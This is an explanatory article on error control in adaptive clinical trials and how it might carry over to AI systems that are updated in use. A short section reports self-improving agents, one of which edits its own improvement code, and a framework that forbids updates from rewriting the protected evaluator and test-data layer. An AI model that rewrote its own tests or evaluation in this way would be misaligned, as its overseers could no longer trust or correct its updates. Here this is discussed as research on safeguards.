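# Error control for AI systems that adapt in use: what adaptive clinical trials offer

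## What a false-positive guarantee means when the rules can change

An adaptive clinical trial can change while it runs, based on the results so far. Its organisers may stop early, recruit more patients than planned, or drop a dose that is doing badly. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA, formerly EMEA) accept these trials as evidence for a new drug only if the chance of declaring a useless treatment effective stays under a fixed limit, usually 2.5%, however the trial changes.

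AI systems also change while in use. A company retrains the model inside its X-ray software, an agent (an AI program that carries out tasks on its own) gets new tools, and some experimental agents rewrite their own code. Each change comes with a claim that the new system is better than the old one, or at least no worse, and some of those claims are false. Several research groups have tried to apply the trial statisticians' limit here. Whether this works depends on what the limit covers, which is easiest to see in an ordinary trial with two groups of patients.

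### One trial, one test

Between 1972 and 1974, doctors gave patients with advanced non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, either CP (cytoxan and prednisone) or CVP (the same two drugs plus vincristine). *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports that tumours shrank in 23 of the 67 patients on CP (34%) and 31 of the 59 on CVP (53%).

Did vincristine help, or did the CVP group get lucky? The null hypothesis is the statement a test tries to reject, here that the two combinations shrink tumours equally often. Suppose it is true. Then the best guess at the shared response rate comes from pooling everybody: 54 of 126, or 43%. Two groups of this size with the same underlying rate will still differ by chance, and the typical size of that difference (its standard error) is

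√(0.43 × 0.57 × (1/67 + 1/59)) ≈ 0.088,

or 8.8 percentage points. The observed gap was 18.2 points. Dividing one by the other gives a z-score of 2.06: the gap lies 2.06 standard errors from zero. Chance alone produces a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 4% of the time. That 4% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which would also depend on how promising vincristine looked before anyone ran the trial.

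A Type I error, or false positive, is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. Trial organisers limit its rate by fixing a level, alpha, and rejecting the null hypothesis only when the p-value is no larger than alpha. The usual levels in FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) are 0.05 for a two-sided test, which counts a difference in either direction, and 0.025 for a one-sided test, which counts only benefit. With either test, a claim of benefit requires a z-score of at least 1.96, which a drug with no effect will reach in about one trial in 40.

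The opposite mistake is to miss a drug that works. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a real effect of a stated size exists. If CP truly shrank tumours in 35% of patients and CVP in 55%, a trial with 60 patients in each group would detect the difference only about 60% of the time. Raising the power to 90% would take roughly 125 patients in each group. So a failure to reject is poor evidence that a drug does nothing, especially in a small trial. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found eight whose planners had assumed a doubling of median survival or disease-free time, which made 30 to 50 patients per treatment appear to be enough.

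### Looking more than once

The lymphoma trial's final result appears to favour vincristine, with p below 0.05, but Pocock called it "interesting but inconclusive". He supposed that the organisers had planned to analyse the results five times, after about every 25 patients, and to stop as soon as a difference was significant. At the first analysis CVP led, with 5 responses in 11 patients against 3 in 14. The two treatments were nearly level by the third, at 17 of 36 and 18 of 40, and the gap had opened again by the fifth. Under such a plan, even a drug with no effect would have five chances to reach significance by luck.

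Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe analysed this problem mathematically in 1969. McPherson then boiled it down to a two-page note for doctors in 1974, whose history Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount. Pocock's table of the same effect assumes equally spaced looks, a test at 5% each time, and no real difference between the treatments:

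| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

Five tests on five separate sets of patients would give 23%. The figure here is lower because each look includes all the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree. But the false-positive rate keeps rising with more looks. Even with no real effect, the z-score keeps fluctuating as patients arrive, and with enough patients it will eventually cross 1.96 or any other fixed threshold.

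It can seem odd that the verdict therefore depends on what the organisers would have done at earlier looks, even though they did nothing at those looks. With the same 126 patients and the same z-score of 2.06, the p-value is 0.04. That is significant at the 5% level if the organisers had planned a single analysis, but not if they had planned five, because the threshold at each look must then be 0.0158 to keep the total error rate at 5%. The general method for setting such thresholds is alpha spending, which divides one permitted error rate over several looks.

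An error rate describes how often a procedure would go wrong across all the ways the data might have come out, so it can't be determined from one data set alone. In Pocock's survey, investigators on 33 of the 40 trials had looked at their results early, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. No one could have computed a false-positive rate for those 22 trials, because their investigators had not decided what would end them.

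### Changes planned in advance

Planning allows a trial to be flexible and still limit its false-positive rate. FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" in response to data accumulating in the trial. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, is stricter about timing. Its draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) requires the possible changes to be in the protocol before the trial starts. Under an EMA definition reproduced in *Adaptive designs in clinical trials*, a design is adaptive only if it fully controls the Type I error.

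The most common adaptation is early stopping. The organisers of PARADIGM-HF, a heart-failure trial, planned three interim analyses (looks at the data before the planned end) and stopped the trial after the third, when the new drug's advantage crossed the threshold they had set. Another adaptation is changing the sample size. In a trial of eliprodil for severe head injury, the organisers increased the sample from 400 patients to 450 after an interim check on the combined outcomes of both groups. STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial, compared several treatments with one control group, and its design let investigators drop treatments that were doing poorly. Organisers can also narrow the population, for example by recruiting only patients with a certain genetic marker after the midpoint. Or they can change the allocation so that new patients are more likely to join whichever group has done better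 so far.

Some adaptations produce extra false positives even though nobody runs a second formal test. FDA gives the example of a team that compares the drug's effect in the whole population and in a subgroup halfway through the trial, continues with whichever group shows the larger effect, and then tests that group at the 2.5% level with the early patients included. The false-positive rate rises because early results that favored the chosen group partly by chance are counted again as evidence for the drug.

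EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) attributes inflation of the false-positive rate to any opportunity to choose the most favourable of several analyses. Without that opportunity there is no inflation, so a drug that must succeed on both of two outcomes needs no correction, although it can fail on either one.

### Which hypotheses are true

When a drug needs to succeed on only one of several tests, each added test raises the chance of a false positive. In EMEA's example of five subgroups, each tested independently at 2.5%, the chance of at least one false positive is 12%. FDA puts it at about 22% for ten independent outcomes. This probability, called the familywise error rate, is too high in both cases, even though 2.5% is acceptable for a single test.

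Controlling the familywise rate can mean two very different things. Suppose a trial measures ten outcomes. The statisticians first run an overall test, at the 2.5% level, for whether the drug has any effect. They test each outcome, also at 2.5%, only if the overall test passes. If the drug has no effect on any of the ten outcomes, they stop after the overall test 97.5% of the time, so the familywise rate is at most 2.5%. This is weak control, which *Methods and Applications of Statistics in Clinical Trials, Volume 2* describes as control under the assumption that every null hypothesis is true.

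If the drug works very well against pain but does nothing for the other nine outcomes, the overall test passes almost every time. Each of the nine true null hypotheses then has a 2.5% chance of being rejected, and if the tests are independent, the familywise error rate is about 20%. Strong control rules this out because the limit must hold whichever null hypotheses are true. EMEA treats strong control as the minimum for confirmatory claims in trials with several treatment groups. Weak control would be nearly worthless for AI updates, since any long series of updates is likely to include both real improvements and changes that don't help.

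Regulators apply the same worst-case reasoning to other unknowns. FDA defines the Type I error probability as the maximum over all scenarios in which the null hypothesis holds. Those scenarios can differ in nuisance parameters, which are quantities the trial is not testing but that can affect the error rate, such as the control group's response rate.

The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, chooses the trial's design and gains from a false positive, which harms the patients who take the drug. A limit on false positives that held only on average over plausible scenarios would be easier to meet, but it would leave the sponsor room to steer towards scenarios where it failed. This could happen without dishonesty, though Pocock did remark that repeated testing gives "the unscrupulous investigator ample scope". A stricter limit reduces the trial's power, and patients lose when a good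 drug fails its trial. The sponsor loses too, so it has its own reason to guard against that error.

### The unit of a guarantee

A false-positive limit also needs a unit over which errors are counted, and in clinical trials that unit is normally one trial. ICH refers to false positives "within a trial", and EMEA left the error level for a whole application, which may rest on several trials, to a separate document. No one limits the errors across all the trials a regulator reviews. If companies ran separate trials of 100 useless drugs, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, there would be a 92% chance that at least one drug passed.

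Regulators can accept a guarantee that covers each decision separately, because a mistake about one drug does not usually become the starting point for the next. With an AI system, it often does. Suppose developers test a new update every week with a 2.5% false-positive rate, and none of the updates improves anything. Even if every test keeps to that rate and the tests are independent, the developers have a 73% chance of accepting at least one useless update within a year. They will then build later updates on top of it.

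*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for self-improving systems that controls error over the longest possible period, the system's whole life. It bounds the probability of ever accepting a non-improving update, whatever the mix of good and bad candidates. With the bound at 5%, and if the assumptions hold, at least 19 in 20 such systems would never make a false acceptance. This guarantee is much stronger than a 5% error rate per update and requires much more evidence. It also counts accepting an update with exactly zero effect as an error, even though such an update may do no harm.

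### Three kinds of change

If an error rate belongs to a procedure, then after a change we need to ask whether the procedure is still the same. The answer depends on which of three kinds of change it is.

(a) A fixed rule responds to data. PARADIGM-HF could have ended at any of four points, but the rule for ending it was fixed before the first patient enrolled. Someone could have programmed that rule in advance, simulated a million trials of a useless drug and counted the false positives. Wu and colleagues give an AI example, a frozen training procedure that produces a different model on each random run although its code, data and scoring stay the same. Repeated runs can show that the procedure is better on average, but not that each model it produces is better.

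(b) One frozen version replaces another. A version is a system's complete configuration, including everything that can change its decisions. PREVAIL II, a trial of an Ebola treatment, allowed investigators to replace the control group's standard care with any drug that proved effective during the trial. In Wu and colleagues' short demonstration with an image classifier, the gate accepted one newly trained model, then rejected a second that the team had trained from the first. Evidence for a replacement applies only to the two versions compared.

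(c) The rule for making changes can itself change. The organisers of a trial might see a result just short of the stopping line and bring the next interim analysis forward. FDA rules this out, because timing that depends on the results can inflate the error rate. ICH's guideline does not cover unplanned amendments made after surprising interim results. In AI, *Gödel Agent* (2024) describes an agent that can edit the code it uses to improve itself. In 4 of 100 runs on a set of school mathematics problems, the agent stopped unexpectedly, typically because it had edited that code and could no longer improve itself. Wu and colleagues forbid the equivalent in their system. Candidate updates cannot rewrite the protected layer that holds the evaluator, the access to test data and the record of how much of the error allowance has been used, and any change to that layer needs its own argument for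 validity.

Whether a change counts as a change of rules depends partly on whether one looks at a single step or the whole process. A long series of replacements under one unchanging test is, as a whole, a fixed rule for responding to data, which is why a lifetime guarantee for it is possible. Even the self-editing agent can be treated as a fixed procedure if someone can restart it from the same code a hundred times. In 14 of 100 such runs, it ended with worse performance than it began with, and 14% is a valid error rate for that agent on those problems. But a system in use runs only once, on data that nobody can replay. If it can rewrite its own test during that run, an error rate calculated for the original test no longer covers what it does next.

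## Dividing an error budget over repeated looks

With five looks at the data, a group-sequential design reduces the false-positive rate from an uncorrected 14% to 5%. The organisers plan several looks, each after another group of patients, and set a stricter threshold for each. They divide the 5%, called the trial's error budget, among the looks. There is more than one way to do this, and some statisticians now argue that a trial doesn't need a planned division.

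### Two boundaries

In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look. For five equally spaced looks, the threshold is a z-score of 2.413. To find this number, a statistician assumes the two treatments are equally good. The z-score at each look then follows the standard bell curve, and the correlation between any two looks is known (√(1/5), or about 0.45, for the first and fifth). A computer searches for the threshold that at least one of the five scores will pass, in either direction, 5% of the time.

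Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a different boundary in 1979. It starts very high and falls with each look. At look k of five, the threshold is 2.04 × √(5/k).

| Look | Pocock z | Two-sided p | O'Brien-Fleming z | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 0.016 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.413 | 0.016 | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2.413 | 0.016 | 2.63 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 2.413 | 0.016 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
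| 5 | 2.413 | 0.016 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The O'Brien-Fleming rule stops the trial only if the z-score would still be at least 2.04 at the end, even if all the remaining patients showed no difference between the treatments. Those patients would dilute the early advantage and shrink the z-score, so stopping after a fifth of the patients requires a very large difference.

The lymphoma trial's final z-score of 2.06 is too low to claim a benefit from vincristine under Pocock's boundary, but just high enough under O'Brien-Fleming. An investigator who could choose the boundary after seeing the data would have an error rate above 5%.

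Pocock's boundary gives a better chance of stopping early, but a trial that continues to the end then needs a test statistic well above 1.96. It also tends to need more patients. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, a reanalysis of a bone-marrow cancer trial, calculates that a design with two interim looks needs 702 patients with O'Brien-Fleming spending and 838 with Pocock's. According to FDA, a single look at the halfway point with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary still reduces the average number of patients by roughly 15%, if the drug works as well as the planners assumed and the trial has 90% power.

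*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares the other two rules with an even simpler one, the Peto boundary, which requires p below 0.001 at each of the first four looks and below 0.05 at the last. The overall false-positive rate slightly exceeds 5%, because the four early looks add at most 0.1 percentage points each, or 0.4 in total.

### Spending functions

These boundaries assume a fixed number of looks at fixed points. In practice, the committee that monitors a trial meets on calendar dates, and patients enrol faster or slower than expected. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a more flexible approach, which fixes in advance how much of the error budget the trial may have used by each stage of its progress.

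Progress here means the information fraction, t, which runs from 0 to 1. In a simple trial, it is the number of patients with results divided by the planned maximum. In a survival trial, it is usually the number of deaths or relapses divided by the planned number, because patients who are still well contribute little to the comparison. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* gives the general definition, which is the current precision of the estimated effect divided by its precision at the planned end, where precision is one divided by the variance of the estimate.

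A spending function α*(t) gives the total false-positive probability that the trial may have used by information fraction t. It starts at α*(0) = 0, never decreases, and ends at α*(1) = α. Lan and DeMets gave two that roughly reproduce the older boundaries, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes. For a one-sided test they are

O'Brien-Fleming type: α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

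Pocock type: α*(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution, is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value the variable exceeds with probability α/2.

In a one-sided test at 2.5% with one interim look at half the information, the Pocock-type function spends about ten times as much of the error budget by that look as the O'Brien-Fleming type (0.0155 versus 0.0015). The O'Brien-Fleming figure comes from dividing z = 2.24 by √0.5, which gives 3.17. A standard normal variable exceeds 3.17 with probability 0.00076, and doubling that gives 0.0015. The Pocock figure is 0.025 × ln(1 + 1.718 × 0.5), or 0.025 × 0.62.

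| | O'Brien-Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| Spent at the halfway look | 0.0015 | 0.0155 |
| z-score needed to stop there | 2.96 | 2.16 |
| Left for the final analysis | 0.0235 | 0.0095 |
| z-score needed at the end | 1.97 | 2.20 |
| One-sided p-value needed at the end | 0.0245 | 0.0139 |

Taken alone, the threshold in the last row allows a higher probability of a false positive than the 0.0095 left in the budget. This is correct because 0.0095 is the probability of crossing at the end without having crossed at halfway. Many trials of a useless drug that end with a high z-score also had one halfway through, and those already count against the first look's share of the budget, so the final threshold can be a little looser.

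The stomach-cancer trial protocol *Effect of Helicobacter pylori eradication on remnant stomach neoplasms after curative gastrectomy* uses this design, with one interim look planned after half of about 66 events. The two-sided significance levels are 0.003 at the interim look and 0.049 at the end, twice the one-sided levels in the table.

### What the organisers may change

The spending function has to stay fixed, but the number and timing of looks can change, and the amounts spent will still add up to 0.025. Suppose the committee above adds a meeting at 75% of the information because enrolment is slow. The O'Brien-Fleming type allows a total of 0.0097 by then. The trial has already spent 0.0015, so the new look gets 0.0081, and about 0.0153 remains for the final analysis.

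This works only if the observed effect doesn't influence when the looks happen. Each schedule has a total error rate of 2.5% when every trial follows it. But a committee that has seen the interim result can tell which schedule gives this trial the better chance of crossing the boundary. If it picks that schedule each time, the overall error rate rises above 2.5%.

FDA asks sponsors to plan a target number of looks, an approximate schedule, and reasons for changing the schedule that are statistically independent of the estimated effect. For example, a sponsor might plan a look every six months, with extra looks if enrolment falls far behind.

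The planned maximum sample size also matters, because the information fraction is calculated from it. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* simulated online experiments that kept collecting data well past their planned size. The group-sequential test had used up its 5% error budget by the planned end, and the extra looks raised the false-positive rate to 7 or 8%.

Stopping a trial because the drug looks hopeless can only reduce the number of false positives, so a trial can have a "futility" rule that the committee is free to ignore. ICH generally recommends this nonbinding kind. A binding rule lets the organisers relax the threshold for success a little, because it stops some trials that would later have succeeded by chance. But if they break the rule and continue the trial, FDA will probably treat it as a failure whatever the final result.

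### Betting against the null hypothesis

A second family of tests, which goes back to the sequential test Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, needs no schedule and no maximum. After each observation, Wald's test computes a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that observation if the drug works as hoped divided by its probability if the drug does nothing. The test multiplies these ratios together as the data arrive. It rejects the null hypothesis if the product reaches an upper limit, and stops without rejecting it if the product falls to a lower one.

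If the drug does nothing, each ratio averages 1. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) defines an e-value as any non-negative statistic whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. Each ratio is therefore an e-value, and Wald's test without its lower limit is one way of multiplying e-values.

In the betting version that Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) describe in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, patients arrive in pairs, one on the new treatment and one on the old. A gambler starts with $1 and bets a fraction λ of the current money on the new treatment before each pair's results come in. The money is multiplied by 1 + λ if only the patient on the new treatment responds, and by 1 − λ if only the patient on the old treatment responds. If both respond or neither does, the money stays the same.

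Suppose λ is 0.4, so that a win multiplies the money by 1.4 and a loss by 0.6. Here are ten invented pairs:

| Pair | Who responded | Factor | Money after the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | new treatment only | 1.4 | $1.40 |
| 2 | both | 1 | $1.40 |
| 3 | new treatment only | 1.4 | $1.96 |
| 4 | old treatment only | 0.6 | $1.18 |
| 5 | new treatment only | 1.4 | $1.65 |
| 6 | new treatment only | 1.4 | $2.30 |
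| 7 | neither | 1 | $2.30 |
| 8 | new treatment only | 1.4 | $3.23 |
| 9 | old treatment only | 0.6 | $1.94 |
| 10 | new treatment only | 1.4 | $2.71 |

If both treatments have the same response rate p, a win and a loss each have probability p(1 − p), so the bet is fair. Because this is true for every p, nobody has to estimate the response rate, which is a nuisance parameter.

The money in the last column is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that remains valid whenever the test stops. For a one-sided test at 2.5%, the gambler rejects the null hypothesis on reaching $40, which is 1/0.025. This threshold stays the same however many pairs are observed. With these bets, reaching $40 would take at least 11 wins.

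The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on first reaching $40, or after N pairs if that never happens. No quitting rule can make a fair game profitable, so the average amount at quitting is still $1. The runs that reached $40 contribute at least $40 times their probability to that average, and the other runs can't contribute less than zero, so the probability of reaching $40 is at most 1/40. This holds for every N, so it also holds for a game that never ends.

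The gambler may change λ between pairs, using anything learned so far, as long as the bet comes before the result. A bad choice lowers the test's power but does not weaken control of the error rate. In a simulation by Sokolova and Sokolov, with true response rates of 30% and 45% and at most 200 pairs, the test detected the benefit 72% of the time with λ at 0.31, but only 12% at 0.1 and 59% at 0.5. The false-positive rate never went above 1.4%.

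The best λ for a given pair of response rates is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, divided by their sum. For 35% and 55%, the rates used earlier for CP and CVP, this is 0.39. The logarithm of the money then grows by about 0.04 per pair on average. Since ln 40 is 3.69, reaching $40 takes roughly 93 pairs, though an unlucky run can take far longer.

Pairing the lymphoma patients at random should give about 20 pairs in which only the CVP patient responded and 10 in which only the CP patient did. With λ at 0.4, these results would be worth 1.4²⁰ × 0.6¹⁰, or about $5, which is some evidence for vincristine but far below $40.

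### Confidence sequences

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated to contain the true effect in 95% of trials. Like a p-value, it loses its guarantee if someone keeps recalculating it as the data arrive. A confidence sequence is a series of ranges that, with 95% probability, all contain the true effect.

An analyst can build a confidence sequence by running a separate e-process to test each possible effect size, including zero. At any moment, the range consists of the effect sizes whose e-processes have not yet reached 1/α, which is 20 for a 95% sequence. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a 95% sequence ever excludes the true effect size is at most 5%.

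This makes the range wider. Sokolova and Sokolov reanalysed a 1965 trial of operations for duodenal ulcers, in which 7 of 100 patients died after operation A and 1 of 100 after operation B. The sequence put the difference in death rates between −3.4 and 15.4 percentage points, so it did not rule out equal risk.

The same reanalysis shows that these tests can reach opposite verdicts from identical totals, depending on the order of the patients. Operations B and C each had one death in 100, but the e-process comparing A with B peaked at 15.3 and the one comparing A with C peaked at 45.8. Only the second is high enough to reject. The original order of the patients was no longer available, so Sokolova and Sokolov had simulated a random one. With a fixed bet, the peak depends on how many of A's deaths come before the other group's single death. Group-sequential tests also depend on the order of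 the patients, but only through the totals at a few planned looks.

### How much power open-ended validity costs

Sokolova and Sokolov provide software for e-processes and favour their wider use, but their own simulations show group-sequential tests ahead. All of these cases have at most 200 patients per group and a one-sided level of 2.5%:

| Response rates | Looks | Power, group-sequential | Power, e-process |
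|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 45% | 5 | 87% | 69% |
| 30% and 45% | 20 | 86% | 72% |
| 30% and 40% | 20 | 53% | 29% |
| 10% and 30% | 20 | 99.9% | 98% |

The gap nearly disappears for large effects and is largest for small ones, which are common in medicine. The e-process did not compensate by needing fewer patients. With rates of 30% and 45% and 20 looks, both methods used about 140 patients per group on average.

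Part of the explanation is that the e-process did not use all of its error budget. Its false-positive rate in that case was 1.2%, less than half of what the rules allow. If the trial ends when the gambler holds $8, short of the $40 threshold, some of the budget goes unused.

Spotify's engineers found a similar gap in power with 500 users per group and a one-sided significance level of 5%. Group-sequential tests with the correct planned sample size had 89 to 93% power, while open-ended tests, which are valid at any stopping time, had 67 to 77%. With 14 looks, even the crude method of testing at 5% divided by 14 each time did about as well as the best open-ended test. Spotify uses group-sequential tests and was explaining that choice, but its results agree with those of Sokolova and Sokolov, who lean toward open-ended tests. Spotify's engineers also report that the calculations for group-sequential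 thresholds become unmanageable beyond a few hundred looks.

Long and van Zwet (2026) used the results of more than 20,000 randomised trials to estimate how much larger a sample e-processes need than an ordinary single test at the end of a trial. They simulated how each trial's data might have accumulated, up to five times its original size. To reach significance as often as the single test, the e-processes needed a planned maximum of about 1.8 times the original sample, though early stopping brought the average down to about 1.5 times. Part of the increase is needed because e-processes allow repeated looks at the data, which the single test does not.

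### Whether the loss is necessary

In *Anytime Validity is Free*, Koning and van Meer (2025) argue that flexibility need not reduce power. Their opening example shows such a loss. With 100 observations and a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations, an ordinary z-test has 91% power. Wald's test has 79% even when the effect size is specified in advance, and 47% when it has to be estimated as the data arrive.

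Their alternative is to keep the ordinary test and track, after each observation, the probability that it will reject at the end, calculated as if the null hypothesis were true. This probability starts at α. Under the null hypothesis, it rises and falls like a gambler's money in a fair game, so Ville's argument applies and anyone may stop at any time. At the 100th observation, it becomes 1 if the ordinary test rejects and 0 if it doesn't, so no power is lost.

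They acknowledge that the tracked probability never quite reaches 1 before the planned end. In a trial at the 2.5% level, a halfway z-score of 2.96 is just enough to stop for success under O'Brien-Fleming spending. But the tracked probability at that point is only about 0.58, because if the drug did nothing, the final score would still fall below 1.96 in 42% of cases. That probability is too low for a committee to stop the trial and announce a benefit.

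If the trial has to end early for some other reason, such as lack of money, a later trial can use this number, 58%, as its significance level for new patients. The whole procedure will still have an error rate of 2.5%. So organisers who can wait until the planned end for a verdict get anytime validity without losing power. Those who want a verdict early lose some power at the end, as with any group-sequential boundary.

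Brannath and Fischer show that the two families are formally the same, because any group-sequential or other adaptive design can be rewritten as a series of bets, and vice versa. The families differ in how they treat the last bet. Suppose the gambler holds $5, as in the lymphoma example, and one group of patients remains. The gambler can stake everything on a result that has a one-in-eight chance under the null hypothesis, and end with either $40 or nothing. This amounts to a final test at the 12.5% level that uses the whole error budget. But a gambler with nothing left can't continue if somebody later finds more patients. Keeping some money back preserves that option, but the money is wasted if the trial really is over.

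E-processes may lose so much power in ordinary trials partly because their designers chose bets for testing that could continue indefinitely. Van Rosmalen (2026), in *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment*, instead chose bets based on the current e-value, the significance level and the planned maximum number of patients. In small trials with a single treatment group, the resulting designs were a viable alternative to the best existing ones. It is not yet known whether this holds for large trials with a control group.

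Defenders of open-ended tests put less weight on power and more on what researchers actually do. Grünwald (2026) gives the example of a trial that ends with 50 patients and a p-value of 0.1. The researchers tell their boss that the result is promising, and the boss offers to pay for 30 more patients, but withdraws the offer after hearing the p-value. Although the trial enrolled 50 patients as planned, the p-value is no longer valid, because the trial would have continued if the data had been different. Few research teams could say what their funders would have done in every case. An e-value would still be valid, because it allows any rule for continuing. However, Grünwald adds that an e-value may need recalculating if an instrument could not have recorded values above a certain level, even when no measurement came near that level.

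The case for e-values is strongest where nobody can set a maximum in advance. In *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, ter Schure and Grünwald (2022) propose pooling e-values from separate trials as results come in, with no central authority to enforce a stopping rule. REMAP-CAP, a pneumonia trial with no planned end, began enrolling COVID-19 patients within two days of the pandemic being declared, and Sokolova and Sokolov point out that the timing of its analyses then depended on the course of the pandemic. A series of AI updates with no planned end has no information fraction either. For a single trial with an agreed maximum, though, even Sokolova and Sokolov recommend a group-sequential test as the default, with an e-process as a second record of the evidence.

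## Changing a trial's design after seeing its data

A group-sequential test needs an agreed maximum number of patients, and halfway through a trial the organisers may realise that they agreed on too few. The drug may seem to work, but less well than they assumed, so the trial will probably fall short of significance. If they enrol more patients and analyse everybody together at the end with the ordinary test, the false-positive rate can more than double. Since the 1990s statisticians have had methods that prevent this and allow much bigger changes than a new sample size.

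### How the choice of sample size creates false positives

Suppose a drug has no effect, and the organisers of its trial have results from 100 patients and plan to enrol 100 more. They will claim a benefit if the final z-score is at least 1.96. The table gives the chance of a false positive given the results so far, first if they enrol the planned 100 more patients and then if they enrol whatever number makes a false positive most likely.

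| z-score so far | Chance with the planned 100 | Most dangerous number to add | Chance with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.05% | as many as possible | nearly 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 1,437 | 2.9% |
| 1.0 | 3.8% | 284 | 4.6% |
| 1.7 | 14% | 33 | 16% |
| 2.0 | 22% | none | 100% |

Organisers determined to get a positive result by any means would stop the trial at once if the early lead was already significant. If the lead fell just short, they would add only a few patients, so that the new data had little chance to dilute a lucky start. If the early results were poor, they would add so many patients that those results hardly counted and the trial in effect began again.

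If investigators always used the interim data to choose the number of further patients most likely to produce a false positive, their overall false-positive rate would be 6.2% instead of 2.5%. Michael Proschan and Sally Hunsberger derived this maximum in 1995. *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials* (Graf, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) lists the maximum for other one-sided levels, including 11.5% for a 5% level and 2.7% for a 1% level.

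The figure can be derived by plotting the z-scores of the two stages, each calculated only from that stage's patients, as a point on a plane. If both scores are positive, the worst choice of size gives a false positive whenever the point lies more than 1.96 from the origin, which happens with probability ¼e^(−1.96²/2), or 3.7%. The cases where one score exceeds 1.96 and the other is negative add the remaining 2.5%.

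The FDA warns that the usual correction for two analyses, which halves the significance level, would not be enough. The false positive rate could still reach 3.3%. Without the correction, the maximum rises from 6.2% to 10.6% if the organisers can also change how many of the new patients join each group. To reach that maximum, they would need to know the average outcome that both groups share when the drug does nothing. Graf and colleagues note that the organisers might know this approximately from earlier trials.

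Enlarging a trial after seeing interim results doesn't always raise the risk of a false positive. Conditional power is the probability that a trial will succeed given its results so far, often calculated as if the true effect equalled the current estimate. *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size* (Broberg, 2013) cites a 2004 proof that, with normally distributed outcomes, the ordinary test stays valid if organisers enlarge the trial only when conditional power is above 50%. In the table, that means an interim z-score of at least 1.39. At 1.7, adding 300 patients instead of 100 lowers the chance of a false positive from 14% to 10%, because early results that were favourable by chance then count for less in the final result.

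### Combining separate p-values

Peter Bauer and Karl Köhne published a more general solution, the combination test, in 1994. It calculates one p-value, p₁, from the patients in the first stage and another, p₂, from the patients who enrol afterwards. It then combines the two using a formula that the organisers chose before the trial.

One such formula is Fisher's product rule, which rejects the null hypothesis if p₁ × p₂ is at most c. If the drug does nothing, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chance that their product is at most c is c(1 − ln c). For a one-sided test at 2.5%, c is 0.0038.

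The inverse normal rule converts each p-value back to a z-score and takes a weighted sum:

Z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, with w₁² + w₂² = 1.

The test rejects the null hypothesis if Z is at least 1.96. The organisers fix the weights in advance, usually setting w₁² to the first stage's planned share of the patients.

If the p-values are 0.10 and 0.01, their product is 0.001, which is below 0.0038, so Fisher's rule rejects the null hypothesis. This product is not itself a p-value, but the formula above converts it to a combined p-value of 0.0079. For the inverse normal rule with equal weights, the z-scores are 1.28 and 2.33, and Z is their sum divided by √2, or 2.55. This gives a combined p-value of 0.0054, so this rule also rejects the null hypothesis.

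The two rules can disagree, so the organisers have to choose one in advance. Fisher's rule is more sensitive to a single very small p-value. It rejects for p-values of 0.50 and 0.005, while the inverse normal rule does not, because Z is only 1.82. With two p-values of 0.07, Z is 2.09 and the product is 0.0049, so only the inverse normal rule rejects.

### Why the second stage can change

Under either rule, the first-stage p-value, p₁, sets the significance level for the second stage. If p₁ is 0.10, Fisher's rule rejects the null hypothesis when the second-stage p-value, p₂, is at most 0.0038/0.10, or 0.038, and the inverse normal rule rejects it when p₂ is at most 0.068. If p₁ is 0.50, the levels fall to 0.0076 for Fisher's rule and 0.0028 for the inverse normal rule.

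The conditional error function gives this level for every possible first-stage result. If the drug does nothing, the levels average 2.5% over all possible values of p₁. The organisers then run a second stage in which the chance of a false positive is no higher than the level for the first-stage result they observed. The overall false-positive rate is the average of those chances, so it is at most 2.5%.

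This argument doesn't depend on the number of new patients, their dose or the organisers' reasons for choosing either. The ordinary test lacks this protection because the chance of a false positive in its second stage depends on how many patients the organisers add, as the table shows.

Brannath and Fischer explain that a trial's organisers have to specify a second stage only for the first-stage result they got, and nobody needs to know what they would have done after a different result.

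The main condition is that, if the null hypothesis is true, p₂ must have at most a 1% chance of falling below 0.01, at most a 5% chance of falling below 0.05, and so on, whatever the value of p₁. A valid test on newly enrolled patients meets this condition.

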